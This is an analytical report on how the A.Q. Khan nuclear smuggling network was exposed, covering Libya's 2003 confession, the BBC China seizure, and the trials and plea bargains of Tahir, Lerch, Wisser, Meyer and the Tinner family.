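The weapon drawings were copies of an old Chinese design, with Chinese notes in the margins. According to Miller, the Libyans had kept them in their original wrapping, a plastic bag from a Pakistani tailor's shop. Libya said it had never acted on the drawings or even had anyone assess them. This surprised the IAEA, given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment, but its inspectors never found any sign of work on a weapon.

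American intelligence had already learned that Khan was the source of a weapon design for Libya, according to *Case Study*. The commission judged that intelligence agencies had known fairly accurately what nuclear equipment Libya owned, though Libya's declarations contained some surprises. The agencies were worse at judging what Libya could do with the equipment. They thought it might have enough enriched uranium for a warhead as early as 2007, but the inspections showed this was unrealistic. Miller, however, says the agencies had underestimated Libya's progress. She may mean how much Libya had bought, since she also credits it with 4,000 P-2 centrifuges. Inspectors found only two complete ones, plus parts.

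The electronic files were probably as valuable as the hardware. Libya at first produced one P-2 drawing and one diagram of the P-1, but later handed over two compact discs with full sets of drawings for both models and instructions for assembling and testing them. Inspectors compared these with what they had seen in Iran, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (August 2004) reported features in common with Iranian centrifuge designs and components. Libya's confession thus also produced evidence about Iran, another of the network's customers.

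### How the confession led to suppliers

The boxes in Taranto pointed to a factory in Malaysia and a trading company in Dubai. By contrast, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) lists 13 countries where firms or people had made or shipped goods for Libya's P-2 order: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

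Libya was one of several sources for this list. It gave the inspectors a place to start by opening its stores, making its scientists available and providing details of what it had paid the network. The inspectors also questioned members of the network, examined shipping records and got help from several governments.

South Africa is probably the best example of what Libya's confession revealed and the seizure didn't. Libya told inspectors that its engineers had visited another African country for training, where they studied a complete set of supporting equipment for the 10,000 centrifuges. South Africa is the only African country on the IAEA's list. The network never shipped the equipment, because Libya changed its policy first. The inspectors reported Libya's account in May 2004, and in September South African police raided Tradefin and found the 11 containers. Nothing public shows that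 Libya's statement led to the raid, and Western intelligence may have known about Tradefin already. But the seized boxes contained only SCOPE's parts and would not have led anyone to South Africa.

The inspectors also traced people who had not known whom they were working for. In December 2006, Libya let them examine microfiches with detailed designs for nuclear plants, including one for extracting plutonium. Libya had received them in the 1980s through a middleman outside Khan's network. The inspectors identified some of the engineering companies involved and interviewed engineers from one of them, who said they had known in 1986 that the work was secret and that the plants were for a hot, dry climate, but not who the client was. Like SCOPE's machinists, they gave useful information only after investigators found them.

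The network had kept a lot from Libya, however, which limited what Libya could reveal. Ma'atouq told Miller that he never knew, or wanted to know, where Khan got most of the goods. Inspectors eventually worked out the uranium hexafluoride's route, but by 2008 they had not established its origin. In 2005, Libya named the company that had sold it some uranium compounds for laboratory use, but the authorities in the country where the company claimed to be based said the labels were false.

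Some of the centrifuge parts Libya had ordered also remained missing. A US State Department official told Arms Control Today that the suppliers might have cheated Libya, the parts might have gone back to the sender, or somebody else might have them.

### What Libya left out

On 29 December 2003, Libya gave the IAEA a four-page summary of more than 20 years of secret nuclear work. The summary mentioned no dealings with Khan's network before 1995.

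Early in 2007, members of the network told inspectors that its relationship with Libya was older than Libya had disclosed. Libya then admitted that one of its officials had met Khan in January 1984 and turned down an offer of centrifuge technology, because Libya lacked the people and resources to use it. Khan and Libya reached an agreement after further meetings between 1989 and 1991, and Libya received some P-1 drawings and components. A UN embargo in 1992 stopped the remaining deliveries, which left much of the equipment in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told the IAEA that they had seen this equipment there and received some of it.

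Libya blamed lost records and repeated reorganisations, which is possible for events that old. It also didn't mention the plutonium plant designs until former employees of the middleman told the inspectors about them. By then, Libya had already admitted to something much worse, so it had little reason to hide either matter.

The American and British teams' failure to find all of Libya's chemical weapons is harder to excuse. After Gaddafi's fall in 2011, Libya's interim government found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had never declared. Yet Tobey reports that the Libyans had taken the teams almost everywhere they asked to go.

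### Why did Libya confess?

Libya's approach in March and its confession in December need separate explanations, because it spent most of the months between them avoiding a confession.

Sanctions best explain the approach. Gaddafi needed foreign investment in his oil industry, and he had agreed to pay the families of the Lockerbie victims $2.7 billion to end his isolation. Saif told Miller that even this would not have been enough and that Libya needed "something bold". Kappes remembered the Libyans showing him a modern clinic standing idle because they had nobody trained to run it. Before the confession, political analysts in American intelligence had suggested that giving up the weapons would be a natural next step for Gaddafi.

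But Gaddafi had wanted better relations for years while he was buying centrifuges. He placed his biggest order in 2000 and was still taking deliveries during the talks. He may have thought he could have both. His wish for sanctions relief does not explain why he changed his mind in late 2003.

The Iraq war affected the timing. According to Miller, as troops gathered in Kuwait, Gaddafi telephoned the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, to say he feared he would be next. Saif denied that fear was the reason but conceded that the invasion was "the best time to play that card". Other Libyans told Miller that the decision came before the invasion. That is hard to reconcile with Libya's six-month refusal to let anyone check its weapons.

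Miller also reports that Gaddafi seemed to lose interest as American forces got into difficulties in Iraq. If so, fear of invasion was weaker in September than in March and does not easily explain why he disclosed more in the autumn. Saddam Hussein was captured on 13 December, the day after the second team finished its visit, so his capture came too late to affect most of the disclosures. Robert Joseph, the American who led the talks in London on 16 December, thought the capture weighed on the Libyans there. It may have helped to get the public statement.

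The programme also had little success. Libya had begun to install groups of 9, 19 and 64 P-1 centrifuges but had not finished any of them when it moved the equipment in April 2002. It had hoped for 20 tons of uranium hexafluoride but received about two. A uranium-processing plant it had bought in the 1980s came without assembly instructions and could not make uranium hexafluoride. *Case Study* suggests that slow progress may have been one reason Gaddafi gave up the programme.

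Ma'atouq disagreed. He told Miller that Libya "definitely would have done it" and had been aiming for a date between 2006 and 2008, though he remembered advising Gaddafi that a bomb would be pointless because Libya had no means of delivering it and no obvious target. His confidence is not strong evidence, because he was defending his life's work and said that ending the programme was like killing his own baby. But the programme was receiving more parts than ever in 2003, which counts against technical failure as the main reason it ended. Its weaknesses probably made it easier to give up without determining when Gaddafi did so.

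John Bolton, the State Department official who had seemed to accept SCOPE's explanation, said the seizure had played "a major, perhaps dispositive role". The presidential commission called it a critical factor. Other officials told reporters in December 2003 only that it was a factor.

The clearest sign of the seizure's effect is the timing of the first visit. Libya had avoided setting a date for months, but the experts arrived 12 days after the Libyans learned of the seizure. Gaddafi had already accepted the idea of visits, so they might have happened eventually, but Tobey and Miller agree that the seizure ended the delay.

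The seizure must also have made the secret less valuable to Gaddafi. Ma'atouq told Miller that Khan's network was a "one-stop shop" and that Libya used no other suppliers. If the Americans knew which ship was carrying Khan's goods, they could probably stop the next one too, and Libya still had no rotors. Gaddafi might never be able to complete the programme he was hiding. He also had less time to trade the secret for anything, because the Americans and British might soon discover the rest without him.

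Keeping the seizure quiet seems to have helped as well. Saif later said this convinced his father that the Americans did not want to humiliate him. If they had announced the seizure in October, Gaddafi might have broken off the talks to avoid looking weak at home.

Without the seizure, Libya would probably still have offered something in return for an end to sanctions. It might have given up its chemical weapons and kept quiet about the centrifuges, at least for a while. But even after the seizure, it took two visits and apparently a recording of its nuclear chief before Libya admitted what the centrifuges were for.

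## Who talked after the network was exposed, and what did they get for it?

Most of Khan's partners started talking only after Libya's confession and the seizure of the BBC China had exposed them. Their statements helped investigators trace the rest of the network and put some of its members on trial. What each man got in return seems to have depended more on which government held him than on how much he said.

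### Tahir talks to the Malaysian police

B.S.A. Tahir, who had run the network's orders from Dubai, gave the fullest early account. CIA and MI6 officers gave his name to the Malaysian police on 10 November 2003; he had not come forward on his own. The police published his account in a press release in February 2004. He named seven middlemen from Germany, Turkey, Britain and Switzerland, including Gotthard Lerch, Peter Griffin and two of the Tinners.

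The published account was misleading about South Africa. Tahir said that Lerch had tried to get pipes in South Africa for Libya's workshop and had failed, even though Libya had already paid. That September, South African police found 11 containers of enrichment equipment packed for shipping. According to the 2012 Tinner judgment of the Bundesstrafgericht, Tahir later told German investigators that the South African work had ended in 2003 and the goods had been ready to ship. The network had planned to send them through Jordan, then considered flying them across Africa, but gave up that idea after the seizure of the BBC China. Tahir's two statements may concern different orders. If they don't, either Tahir or the police held something back in February.

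At first, Malaysia treated Tahir as a cooperative witness. The day after the press release, the police chief said Tahir was still in the country and the IAEA was free to question him, according to The Star's *IGP agency can quiz Tahir* (2004). In May 2004, the government detained him under the Internal Security Act, which allowed indefinite detention without trial. It released him on 6 June 2008. The home minister said Tahir was no longer a security threat, but the police would keep watching him and he could not leave Malaysia for the time being. The minister did not say whether investigators thought he was innocent, the Taipei Times (2008) reported.

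Tahir does not appear to have gained anything by talking. Malaysia never charged him, but that may have been because prosecutors had nothing to charge him with. The police had argued that the centrifuge parts broke no Malaysian law.

His evidence was also harder to use in court than in an investigation. German investigators questioned him through official channels, Swiss prosecutors questioned him by telephone, and ISIS's *South African Documents* includes a statement he gave, among the court papers from the South African case. But the Swiss judges found no record that anyone had formally instructed him in the duties of a witness, so they could not treat his statements as testimony. They used the statements as background and noted that his account agreed with the findings of a centrifuge expert from Urenco.

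### Khan's confession

Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, more than four months after CIA director George Tenet had shown President Musharraf the evidence against him. Former CIA officer James Lawler said Musharraf reacted by threatening to kill Khan and eventually settled on house arrest, according to Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025). Between Tenet's disclosure and Khan's confession, Libya confessed and handed over its drawings, which must have made it much harder for Pakistan to deal with Khan quietly.

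Khan publicly admitted that he had helped pass nuclear secrets to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but his admission gave investigators little to follow up. Musharraf pardoned him, and Pakistan refused to let the IAEA or any foreign government question him, although he was the only person who had dealt with all the customers. Malaysia, by contrast, had offered inspectors access to his deputy, Tahir.

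Khan later went back on his confession. A new Pakistani government relaxed the terms of his house arrest in 2008, and he gave a series of interviews that summer. He said that Musharraf had forced him to act as a "scapegoat" and that the government had known everything, according to Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*. Albright and Rietz thought this second version had little credibility and was mostly an attempt to repair his reputation. They believed he had acted without the government's authority in Iran and Libya, and had gone further in North Korea than it allowed.

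It is hard to know how far to trust either version. Khan gave the first when Musharraf could decide whether to prosecute him, and it suited the government to blame one man. He gave the second when he had a reputation to recover. Foreign investigators might have been able to test both against documents and other witnesses, but Pakistan never allowed it.

### Deals in South Africa

Johan Meyer, the co-owner of Tradefin, got the best terms of anyone. Police arrested him at the start of September 2004 and found the 11 containers at his factory. He faced three charges under South Africa's laws on nuclear energy and weapons of mass destruction. Prosecutors withdrew them on 8 September, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Charges dropped against nuclear accused* (2004).

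Police then arrested Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, the engineers who had brought Meyer the work. By 16 September Meyer had agreed to testify against them, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Nuclear director turns state witness* (2004). The order of events suggests that he gave prosecutors useful information about the two men before the charges against him were dropped. But police had also seized a lot of paperwork with the containers, and it may have led them to Wisser and Geiges without Meyer's help.

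Meyer had little chance of denying his part because the equipment was in his own factory, but he could explain who had ordered it. Wisser and Geiges may have had similar information about Lerch, but by the time they could offer it, prosecutors already had a witness.

Wisser held out for three years before pleading guilty on 4 September 2007. The court sentenced him to 18 years in prison but suspended 15 of them, and he was to serve the other three under house arrest. He also forfeited 6 million rand held in South Africa and €2.85 million held abroad, and promised to cooperate with investigations at home and in other countries, according to US Embassy Pretoria.

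The promise to help abroad did Germany little good. German prosecutors wanted evidence against Lerch from Wisser, who was a German citizen. According to the US Embassy in Berlin's cable *German Court to Resume Trial Against A.Q. Khan-Linked Defendant Gotthard Lerch* (2007), German officials in South Africa tried to contact him but learned nothing useful. The South African authorities objected to the attempt, saying it might endanger their own investigation.

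Germany had sent South Africa ten requests for legal assistance since 2005. South Africa had not answered eight of them, and had informally declined to act on the other two until its own investigation ended, which German officials thought might take three or four years. Germany also suggested that Wisser testify by video link, but South Africa showed no interest. A German official complained that Wisser could move freely in South Africa despite his conviction, which is hard to reconcile with his sentence of house arrest three months earlier.

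Geiges's lawyer said in March 2006 that his client was negotiating a plea bargain, according to the Mail & Guardian (2006), but when Wisser pleaded guilty 18 months later, Geiges still maintained his innocence. The court separated the two cases and postponed Geiges's because he was ill. In February 2008 it gave him a 13-year suspended sentence, according to DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia*. Albright and Rietz instead describe the penalties as five years of conditional imprisonment, mostly under house arrest. Either way, Geiges does not seem to have done much worse than Wisser by waiting, though his health and junior position may have helped him.

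### Why Lerch's first trial stopped

Switzerland arrested Lerch in 2004 and extradited him to Germany the next year. Prosecutors had to drop a treason charge to get him extradited, according to the Los Angeles Times' *German Trial Promises a Look Into the Nuclear Black Market*. He denied everything at his trial, which began in Mannheim on 17 March 2006 and stopped four months later. Dawn's *German on trial over Libya’s N-plan* (2006) reported that the court said he was the first alleged member of the network to face trial.

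There are at least four explanations for the collapse of Lerch's trial. DW reported that the court threw the case out because the government had withheld documents. *You rang, Dr Khan?*, published by the British-American security think tank BASIC, says the trial collapsed after the judges threw out Tahir's testimony that Lerch had earned €28 million. A later DW article, *Nuclear Advice* (2008), blamed the Swiss for shredding bomb plans that the defence wanted as evidence. That cannot be right, because the Swiss government did not order the shredding until November 2007, after the trial had collapsed.

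The most reliable explanation comes from court officials, who told the US Embassy in Berlin that the judges had only suspended the trial, for two reasons. The first was doubt about whether a state court in Mannheim could hear the case, after a change in the law gave such cases to higher courts. The second was that Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Malaysia and South Africa had not answered German requests for help. Dawn's *Briton accused of helping Libya build N bomb* supports the first reason, since the prosecutor had conceded that the Mannheim court might not have jurisdiction. The dispute over Tahir's testimony may well have been part of the second, because Tahir was detained in Malaysia. The court released Lerch on bail, and he got permission to go home to Switzerland.

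The case resumed in Stuttgart in 2008 and ended in a bargain on 16 October. Lerch admitted that he had helped to design and produce the pipe system in South Africa, that it was meant for Libya, and that he had a long association with Khan. In return, the prosecution agreed to a sentence of no more than six years, and he got five and a half. According to *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (US Consulate Frankfurt, 2008), he had already spent 22 months in custody, the judge took off another year because the case had taken so long, and he could expect to spend the rest on probation.

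A prosecutor told the consulate that the prosecution had settled because other governments would not help. Germany had sent 15 requests for assistance, and only Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia had responded properly. The United States and Britain were among those that answered partly or not at all, although their intelligence services had done much to expose the network. South Africa's refusal did the most damage, because much of the evidence was there.

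The settlement left questions about Lerch open. The prosecutor dropped the allegation that Lerch had built and supplied the centrifuge system itself. According to DW, he also said that Lerch had not been a member of Khan's network, which is hard to reconcile with Lerch's own admission. Arms Control Today reported that Germany could not substantiate that Lerch had knowingly taken part in Libya's weapons programme. But The Jerusalem Post's *German engineer guilty of helping Libya with nukes* quotes the judge as saying that Lerch knew what Libya was trying to build.

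The reports may differ because Lerch confessed, so the court did not have to examine the evidence fully. His conviction is therefore good evidence that he helped with the pipe system but weaker evidence of what he knew at the time. Wisser's plea, which names Lerch as a partner, and the later American finding against Lerch are better evidence of what he knew.

Lerch also paid Germany €3.5 million, his estimated earnings. If Tahir was right that Lerch had earned €28 million, Lerch kept nearly 90 per cent of it. Tahir's figure may have been wrong, and the prosecution no longer had to prove it. The consulate expected the deal to spare Lerch further investigation of his years with Khan. It mentioned no duty to help other investigators, so his confession probably ended the questioning.

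### Switzerland destroys the evidence

The Tinners had started working for the CIA before the network was exposed, and the United States tried hard to protect them. When Switzerland began looking into the family in early 2004, American officials privately vouched for them, according to Albright and Rietz. Two Swiss government agencies still reported the brothers, and the attorney general opened a criminal case on 13 October. German police had arrested Urs five days earlier. The Swiss arrested Friedrich and Marco in September 2005.

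Over the next few years, a series of senior American officials asked the Swiss government to treat the Tinners favourably. They also wanted Switzerland not to prosecute the CIA officers who had operated there. They got this in August 2007, when the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, refused to authorise any prosecution for spying or for acting on behalf of a foreign state.

This also protected the Tinners from charges over their CIA work. But it meant that prosecutors could not establish whether the family had helped to expose Libya's programme, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011). The family therefore lost an official inquiry that might have confirmed what they had done.

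On 14 November 2007 the Swiss Federal Council secretly ordered the police to destroy everything they had seized from the Tinner family. Albright and Rietz put it at about 900,000 files, or 500 gigabytes. The government later said that it wanted to keep nuclear weapon designs out of the wrong hands, and IAEA staff supervised the destruction. But the Federal Criminal Court quotes the justice ministry as saying that the United States was pressing Switzerland to hand over the data or destroy all of it. The ministry also warned the Council that destroying the files would probably end the case against the Tinners.

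Critics alleged that the real purpose was to protect the CIA's informants. *Causa Tinner*, a Swiss political chronicle by Hirter, records this allegation and the reply of the new justice minister, Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, that the actual investigation files had survived. Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court later found that the files on the family's work with the Americans were completely gone. Marco said the family's accounts were gone too.

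There was a good case for destroying the weapon designs or locking them up, because they were dangerous. That reason didn't apply to the accounts and records of meetings with the CIA, since nobody could build a bomb with them. The government may have thought it quicker and safer to destroy everything than to sort through 900,000 files. But it knew this would damage the prosecution, and the United States had an obvious interest in that result.

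In January 2009 the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliament's oversight committee, concluded that the order was disproportionate. Its report also described the American pressure, according to Arms Control Today's *Swiss Indict Family for Nuclear Smuggling*.

By then the destruction had proved incomplete. In December 2008 a prosecutor found an archived copy of the federal police's 2006 report on the case, with 39 folders of seized documents. The committee (GPDel) explained that the police had made the copy for their own use before sending the original to the prosecutors. Some of the folders contained information on building nuclear weapons, so the order had not achieved even its official purpose.

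Swiss authorities then spent months fighting among themselves over the folders. On 1 July 2009, the cabinet said it stood by its decision to destroy them. Eight days later, the examining magistrate's office searched federal police premises, according to the Swiss Parliament's timeline of the affair. The justice ministry responded the next day by announcing it would destroy the most dangerous papers. Prosecutors eventually got enough of the rest to build a case, and the government destroyed the remaining copies in March 2013, when the verdicts were final.

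### The Tinners' plea bargain

The three Tinners agreed in 2011 to a shortened procedure in which the court would hear no evidence and could impose no more than five years in prison. On 25 September 2012 the court sentenced Urs to 50 months and Marco to 41. Friedrich received a suspended sentence of 24 months and a fine of 70,200 francs. None of them had to go back to prison. Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail* gives the same prison terms. Albright and Rietz report 2.4 years for Marco, probably a slip, since 41 months is about 3.4 years.

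The judges accepted the bargain reluctantly. They thought the sons deserved five years and Friedrich clearly more, because he had brought his sons into the business and had known Khan longest. But the family in effect got lighter sentences because the government had destroyed the evidence. The prosecutors admitted that they would have serious difficulty proving the case in an ordinary trial, and time limits would soon have ruled out more of the charges. An acquittal would have left the affair unresolved.

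The family got almost no leniency for helping the CIA. The prosecutors had been willing to treat that work as a mitigating factor. But the judges repeatedly asked about it in court and the family refused to describe it, so the judges gave it little weight.

The CIA work even counted against them on one point. Swiss law allows a lighter sentence when a long time has passed since the crime and the offender has behaved well in the meantime. Most of the charges were old enough, but the judges held that working with foreign officials for money was not good behaviour.

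The court applied the same reasoning to the money. It confiscated the part of the CIA's payments that investigators had managed to seize, just under 170,000 francs, because it was a reward for working illegally for a foreign intelligence service. It took far less of Tahir's money, only a small bank account of Urs's and the proceeds from selling his car. The judges agreed not to claim the rest of the 22.5 million francs because nobody could trace it.

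The Tinners may have had good reasons to stay silent. Giving a full account might have broken promises to the CIA, revealed crimes outside the plea bargain, or shown that they had done less than people supposed. Albright and Rietz thought the United States should have told the family from the beginning to cooperate fully with the Swiss, admit their guilt and ask for lower sentences. That might have settled the case years earlier.

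### The engineer who kept working

The case of a fourth Swiss suspect, whom the court calls only A., shows how far one person's decision to switch sides could affect another. Marco had hired A. by early 2003 to design electronic controls for a group of 64 centrifuges. On 18 June, Marco told A. that he was now working with the Americans, and in August he told A. to stop. A. wanted to finish the design anyway, and did so on 11 September.

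As a witness in December 2005, A. described his work to investigators, who made him a suspect in July 2007. The prosecutors assumed he had not intended to help a weapons programme before his talk with Marco, so they charged him only with the 12 weeks of work that followed it. They asked for a suspended financial penalty, a fine of 6,000 francs and the return of the 30,000 francs Marco had paid him.

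The Bundesstrafgericht acquitted A. in its *Urteil vom 12. November 2014* (2014). The judge reasoned that the Tinners had stopped supporting Libya's programme when they began working with the Americans, so A. could not be guilty of helping them with a crime they were no longer committing. Marco's change of sides gave A. a defence that Marco could not use for his own earlier work. Still, A. had answered questions as a witness and then spent seven years as a suspect. He also said that the records of his online chats with Marco, which were among the destroyed files, could have helped to clear him.

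### Time in custody

The table lists the main people who talked, ordered by time in custody, longest first. It includes the Tinners' earlier work for the CIA so that readers can compare the terms.

| Person | What they disclosed | When and to whom | Pressure | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urs Tinner | Worked as a CIA informant; told German investigators about Khan and Tahir; said little in court | CIA by June 2003; police after his arrest in October 2004 | Fear of the Americans and unpaid bills, then arrest | 50 months |
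| B.S.A. Tahir | Named suppliers and described meetings, payments and routes | Malaysian police by February 2004; foreign investigators later | CIA and MI6 had identified him | About 49 months, without charge |
| Marco Tinner | Worked as a CIA informant; wrote a long statement in custody | CIA from June 2003; Swiss prosecutors after September 2005 | As for Urs, plus the CIA's copies of his files | Almost 41 months |
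| Gotthard Lerch | Admitted working on the pipe system | German court, October 2008 | Almost four years of proceedings | 22 months |
| Friedrich Tinner | Said he made the first contact with the CIA; admitted his own part under the plea bargain | CIA by June 2003; Swiss court, 2012 | As for Urs | 5 months |
| Johan Meyer | Agreed to testify against Wisser and Geiges | South African prosecutors, September 2004 | Police had found the containers at his factory | About a week at most |
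| Gerhard Wisser | Admitted his own part; named Khan, Tahir and Lerch | South African court, September 2007 | Trial, with Meyer as a witness | Three years' house arrest; time in jail before trial unclear |
| A.Q. Khan | Admitted helping Iran, Libya and North Korea; later retracted | Pakistani television, February 2004 | Musharraf had American evidence | No prison; house arrest from 2004, relaxed in 2008 |

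Urs and Marco had helped expose the network, yet they were among the three people who spent longest in custody, partly because the CIA could pay them but could not make promises for a Swiss prosecutor. Their connection with the agency may even have lengthened their detention. Swiss courts refused to release them during the investigation because they might flee, and Albright and Rietz suggest that the CIA might have helped them escape. The brothers complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which found their detention reasonable.

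Friedrich arguably did the most to help Khan, but he spent only five months in custody. The time each man spent in custody mostly reflects how long investigators held him before trial, so it is a poor guide to how each country judged what he had done or disclosed. Some of the other sentences were severe on paper, and the Swiss attorney general's office described the prison terms given in Germany and South Africa as lengthy. But Lerch, Wisser and Geiges served little or none of those terms in prison after their convictions.

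Many others were never prosecuted, so they never had to bargain. Albright and Rietz list among them the former head of Bikar Metal's Singapore subsidiary, Peter and Paul Griffin, several Libyans, many subcontractors, and about half a dozen of Khan's closest associates.

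## Which breaks came from participants turning?

Four of the seven main breaks in the Khan case came from participants turning, and turning probably contributed to the other three. But hardly anyone turned until an intelligence service, a police force or a foreign government already had leverage over them. Friedrich Tinner may be an exception, because he told a Swiss court that he had approached the CIA himself. Libya is a partial exception, because it opened the talks about its weapons but disclosed little until the Americans and British caught it taking deliveries.

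The table classifies each break by the source of its decisive information. The later breaks had several causes, so the last column lists the earlier break that mattered most to each.

| Break | Turning or outside detection | Evidence | Likely without an earlier break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA penetration of the network, under way by 2000 | Both: recruited informants, but also intercepts, front companies and copied files | Strong that it happened, weak on who supplied what | No earlier break |
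| Tip about the BBC China, September 2003 | Probably turning, by a recruited informant | Moderate: mainly Urs Tinner's own claim and American officials' private statements | Probably not without the penetration |
| Seizure, October 2003 | A search by outsiders, who probably relied on an informant | Strong on the search, moderate on the source | Almost certainly not without the tip |
| Libya's disclosure, October to December 2003 | Turning: a customer state confessed | Strong | Only in part without the seizure |
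| Tahir's statement, by February 2004 | Turning: he talked after the CIA and MI6 had identified him | Strong that he talked, mixed on accuracy | Probably, but later, without the seizure |
| Khan's confession, February 2004 | Turning: he confessed under pressure from his own government | Strong that he confessed, weak on how much of it was true | Perhaps, but less publicly, without Libya's disclosure |
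| Meyer's testimony, September 2004 | Turning: he agreed to testify after his arrest | Strong | Uncertain without Libya's disclosure |

Several of these breaks combined inside and outside sources. The Washington Times (2004) reported that an intercept by the U.S. National Security Agency led investigators directly to Tahir. If so, investigators found Tahir through outside detection, and only then did he give the statement that counts here as turning.

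The tip about the ship was probably mixed too. According to a press account reposted in OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, the CIA had penetrated the SCOPE factory, and spy satellites followed five containers from Malaysia to Dubai. But satellite images can't show which containers hold centrifuge parts, so the CIA must have picked them out another way. An informant at the factory is the obvious explanation, though intercepted shipping papers could also have identified them.

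### Which breaks needed an earlier one?

The seizure clearly needed the tip. Nothing suggests that a customs officer would have looked inside containers labelled as used machine parts.

Without the seizure, Libya would probably have kept its centrifuges secret for longer, as it had during six months of talks.

Tahir's statement did not depend on Libya's public confession, because the CIA and MI6 gave his name to the Malaysian police more than five weeks before it. The seizure mattered more than the confession, because it gave the two agencies boxes with a Malaysian company's logo on them. The prime minister's son owned most of the company, and the police might have been slower to investigate it if they had only the word of two foreign intelligence services.

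Khan's confession is harder to assess because the pressure on Pakistan came from several directions. In September 2003, before the seizure, the IAEA's governing board asked all countries to help explain where Iran had bought its centrifuge equipment. According to Albright and Hinderstein, "all countries" was diplomatic code for Pakistan. They point out that this pressure arose independently of the ship and Libya. CIA director George Tenet confronted President Musharraf later that month. Tobey reports that on 6 October the US deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, brought Musharraf stronger evidence.

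Musharraf still did not arrest Khan. In early 2004 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, called to warn him that the Americans would go public within a few weeks. By Powell's account, Khan was in custody soon afterwards. Musharraf had seen persuasive evidence months earlier, so the threat of publicity probably influenced him more. Libya's disclosure made that threat much more serious, because international inspectors now had Khan's drawings. Without the disclosure, Musharraf might have restricted Khan quietly, but he would have had less reason to put him on television.

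In South Africa, Libya's disclosure alarmed two participants, Wisser and Meyer, but it seems to have made them think about destroying evidence before it made either of them talk. Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network* quotes two text messages they exchanged afterwards: "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all" and "They fed us to the dogs". The bird was presumably the equipment at Meyer's factory. John Bolton, the former State Department official, told The Washington Times (2010) that everyone in an exposed network tries to "run for cover". More than eight months passed between Libya's announcement and Meyer's arrest, and there is no sign that either man approached the authorities in that time.

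Meyer's testimony also probably did more to help prosecutors prove their case than to expose the network. Albright and Hinderstein write that it led to Wisser's arrest in South Africa, but they add that German authorities had arrested him a month earlier over the same parts and that he was out on bail. Investigators had therefore reached the South African branch without Meyer.

The inquiry into Iran, which began with the exposure of Natanz in 2002, would probably have led investigators to Khan eventually, even if the BBC China had reached Libya. But Iran disclosed much less than Libya did, so investigators would have learned about the suppliers more slowly, and Libya might have received more parts in the meantime.

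### Who broke the network?

Tobey makes the best case that intelligence services broke the network and used insiders to do it. Tenet showed Musharraf the drawings and said that Khan had stolen them from Pakistan and that the Americans had stolen them from Khan. Tenet wrote in his memoir that the CIA had held back because it wanted to remove the network "root and branch".

The timing supports this view. According to Albright and Hinderstein, the American and British governments had decided by early 2003 to take steps to shut down the network. The Tinners did not sign their contract with the CIA until that June. Even if Urs had been an informant since 2000, he did not decide when to expose the network or which ship to stop. The CIA also had sources that did not depend on a participant turning, including the companies that James Lawler's team set up to pose as suppliers.

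However, much of this account comes from people describing their own success. "Stolen" could also mean that an informant handed the drawings over. If the CIA could not have replaced an informant, it seems wrong to call him merely an instrument.

The journalist Douglas Frantz, who co-wrote a book on the case, gives the CIA much less credit. In WHYY's *Peddling armageddon*, an introduction to a radio interview, he says the agency did a brilliant job of finding sources inside the network but failed to act on what they told it. He calls the agency addicted to information. If he is right, the CIA did control when the network ended, and let it run years longer than necessary.

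A second possibility is that a few paid insiders were decisive. The best evidence is that the people who searched the BBC China removed SCOPE's boxes but apparently left behind a Turkish container of centrifuge parts. An agency that could see the whole network through its own surveillance should have known about both, whereas an informant at SCOPE might have known only about the boxes.

This evidence fits Urs Tinner well as the source, but the information could also have come from intercepted SCOPE shipping papers. By 2000, American intelligence knew that Libya was a customer, and it may have learned this from someone else. When Swiss judges asked the Tinners how much their work for the CIA had contributed, they refused to give details.

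Calling the Tinners "paid" may also make them sound too willing. WHYY describes a CIA agent recruiting a Swiss machinist with drinks, dinners and blackmail. If that machinist was Urs, the agency had already chosen him and could threaten him, and money helped secure his cooperation rather than prompting him to come forward.

There is also a good argument that Libya was decisive, because a customer knows what it ordered and what arrived. Iran and North Korea bought from the same network, and the same agencies were watching them, but neither country confessed as Libya did. Albright and Hinderstein wrote in 2006 that investigators had a relatively complete understanding only of what the network had supplied to Libya. Western intelligence and the Tinners' help were available in all three cases, so neither easily explains the difference.

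The comparison is imperfect because Libya's order would have left more evidence than the others even without a confession. It was the largest and most recent order, and workshops still held some of its undelivered goods. The head of Libya's programme also never learned where Khan got most of the equipment, and Libya disclosed little until its opponents had caught it.

On balance, the intelligence services and their informants best explain why the network ended in 2003, and Libya's cooperation best explains why so much came out afterwards. A few paid insiders may have been decisive in the seizure of the ship, but they are much less likely to have been decisive in the case as a whole, because the seized boxes led investigators only to Malaysia and Dubai.

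### Whose turning exposed the most?

A participant can expose only what he knows, so the answer depends partly on how the network was organised. Tahir told the Malaysian police that it was a loose network with no rigid hierarchy. *Ringing in Proliferation*, by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery (2005), instead describes nuclear and missile networks as star-shaped, with a hub at the centre and spokes to everyone else. In a network like that, the person at the hub can identify nearly everyone, but other participants can identify only the hub and perhaps a neighbour.

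Montgomery's hubs are states, such as Pakistan, that have built up their own programmes and then help others. He argues that the United States should concentrate on them, using both benefits and credible threats. Braun and Chyba's *Proliferation Rings* instead describes networks of such states exchanging nuclear technology, weapon designs and missiles. If several states can supply one another, the loss of one may not stop the trade.

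Each description fits part of Khan's business. Pakistan and North Korea apparently traded centrifuges for missiles, which looks like a ring. Libya paid money and is not known to have supplied any technology, so its purchase looks more like a star.

The suppliers to Libya also had a centre, despite what Tahir said, because most orders, payments and shipments went through him. But he was right that the network did not depend on one leader, since it kept delivering after Khan lost his laboratory in 2001.

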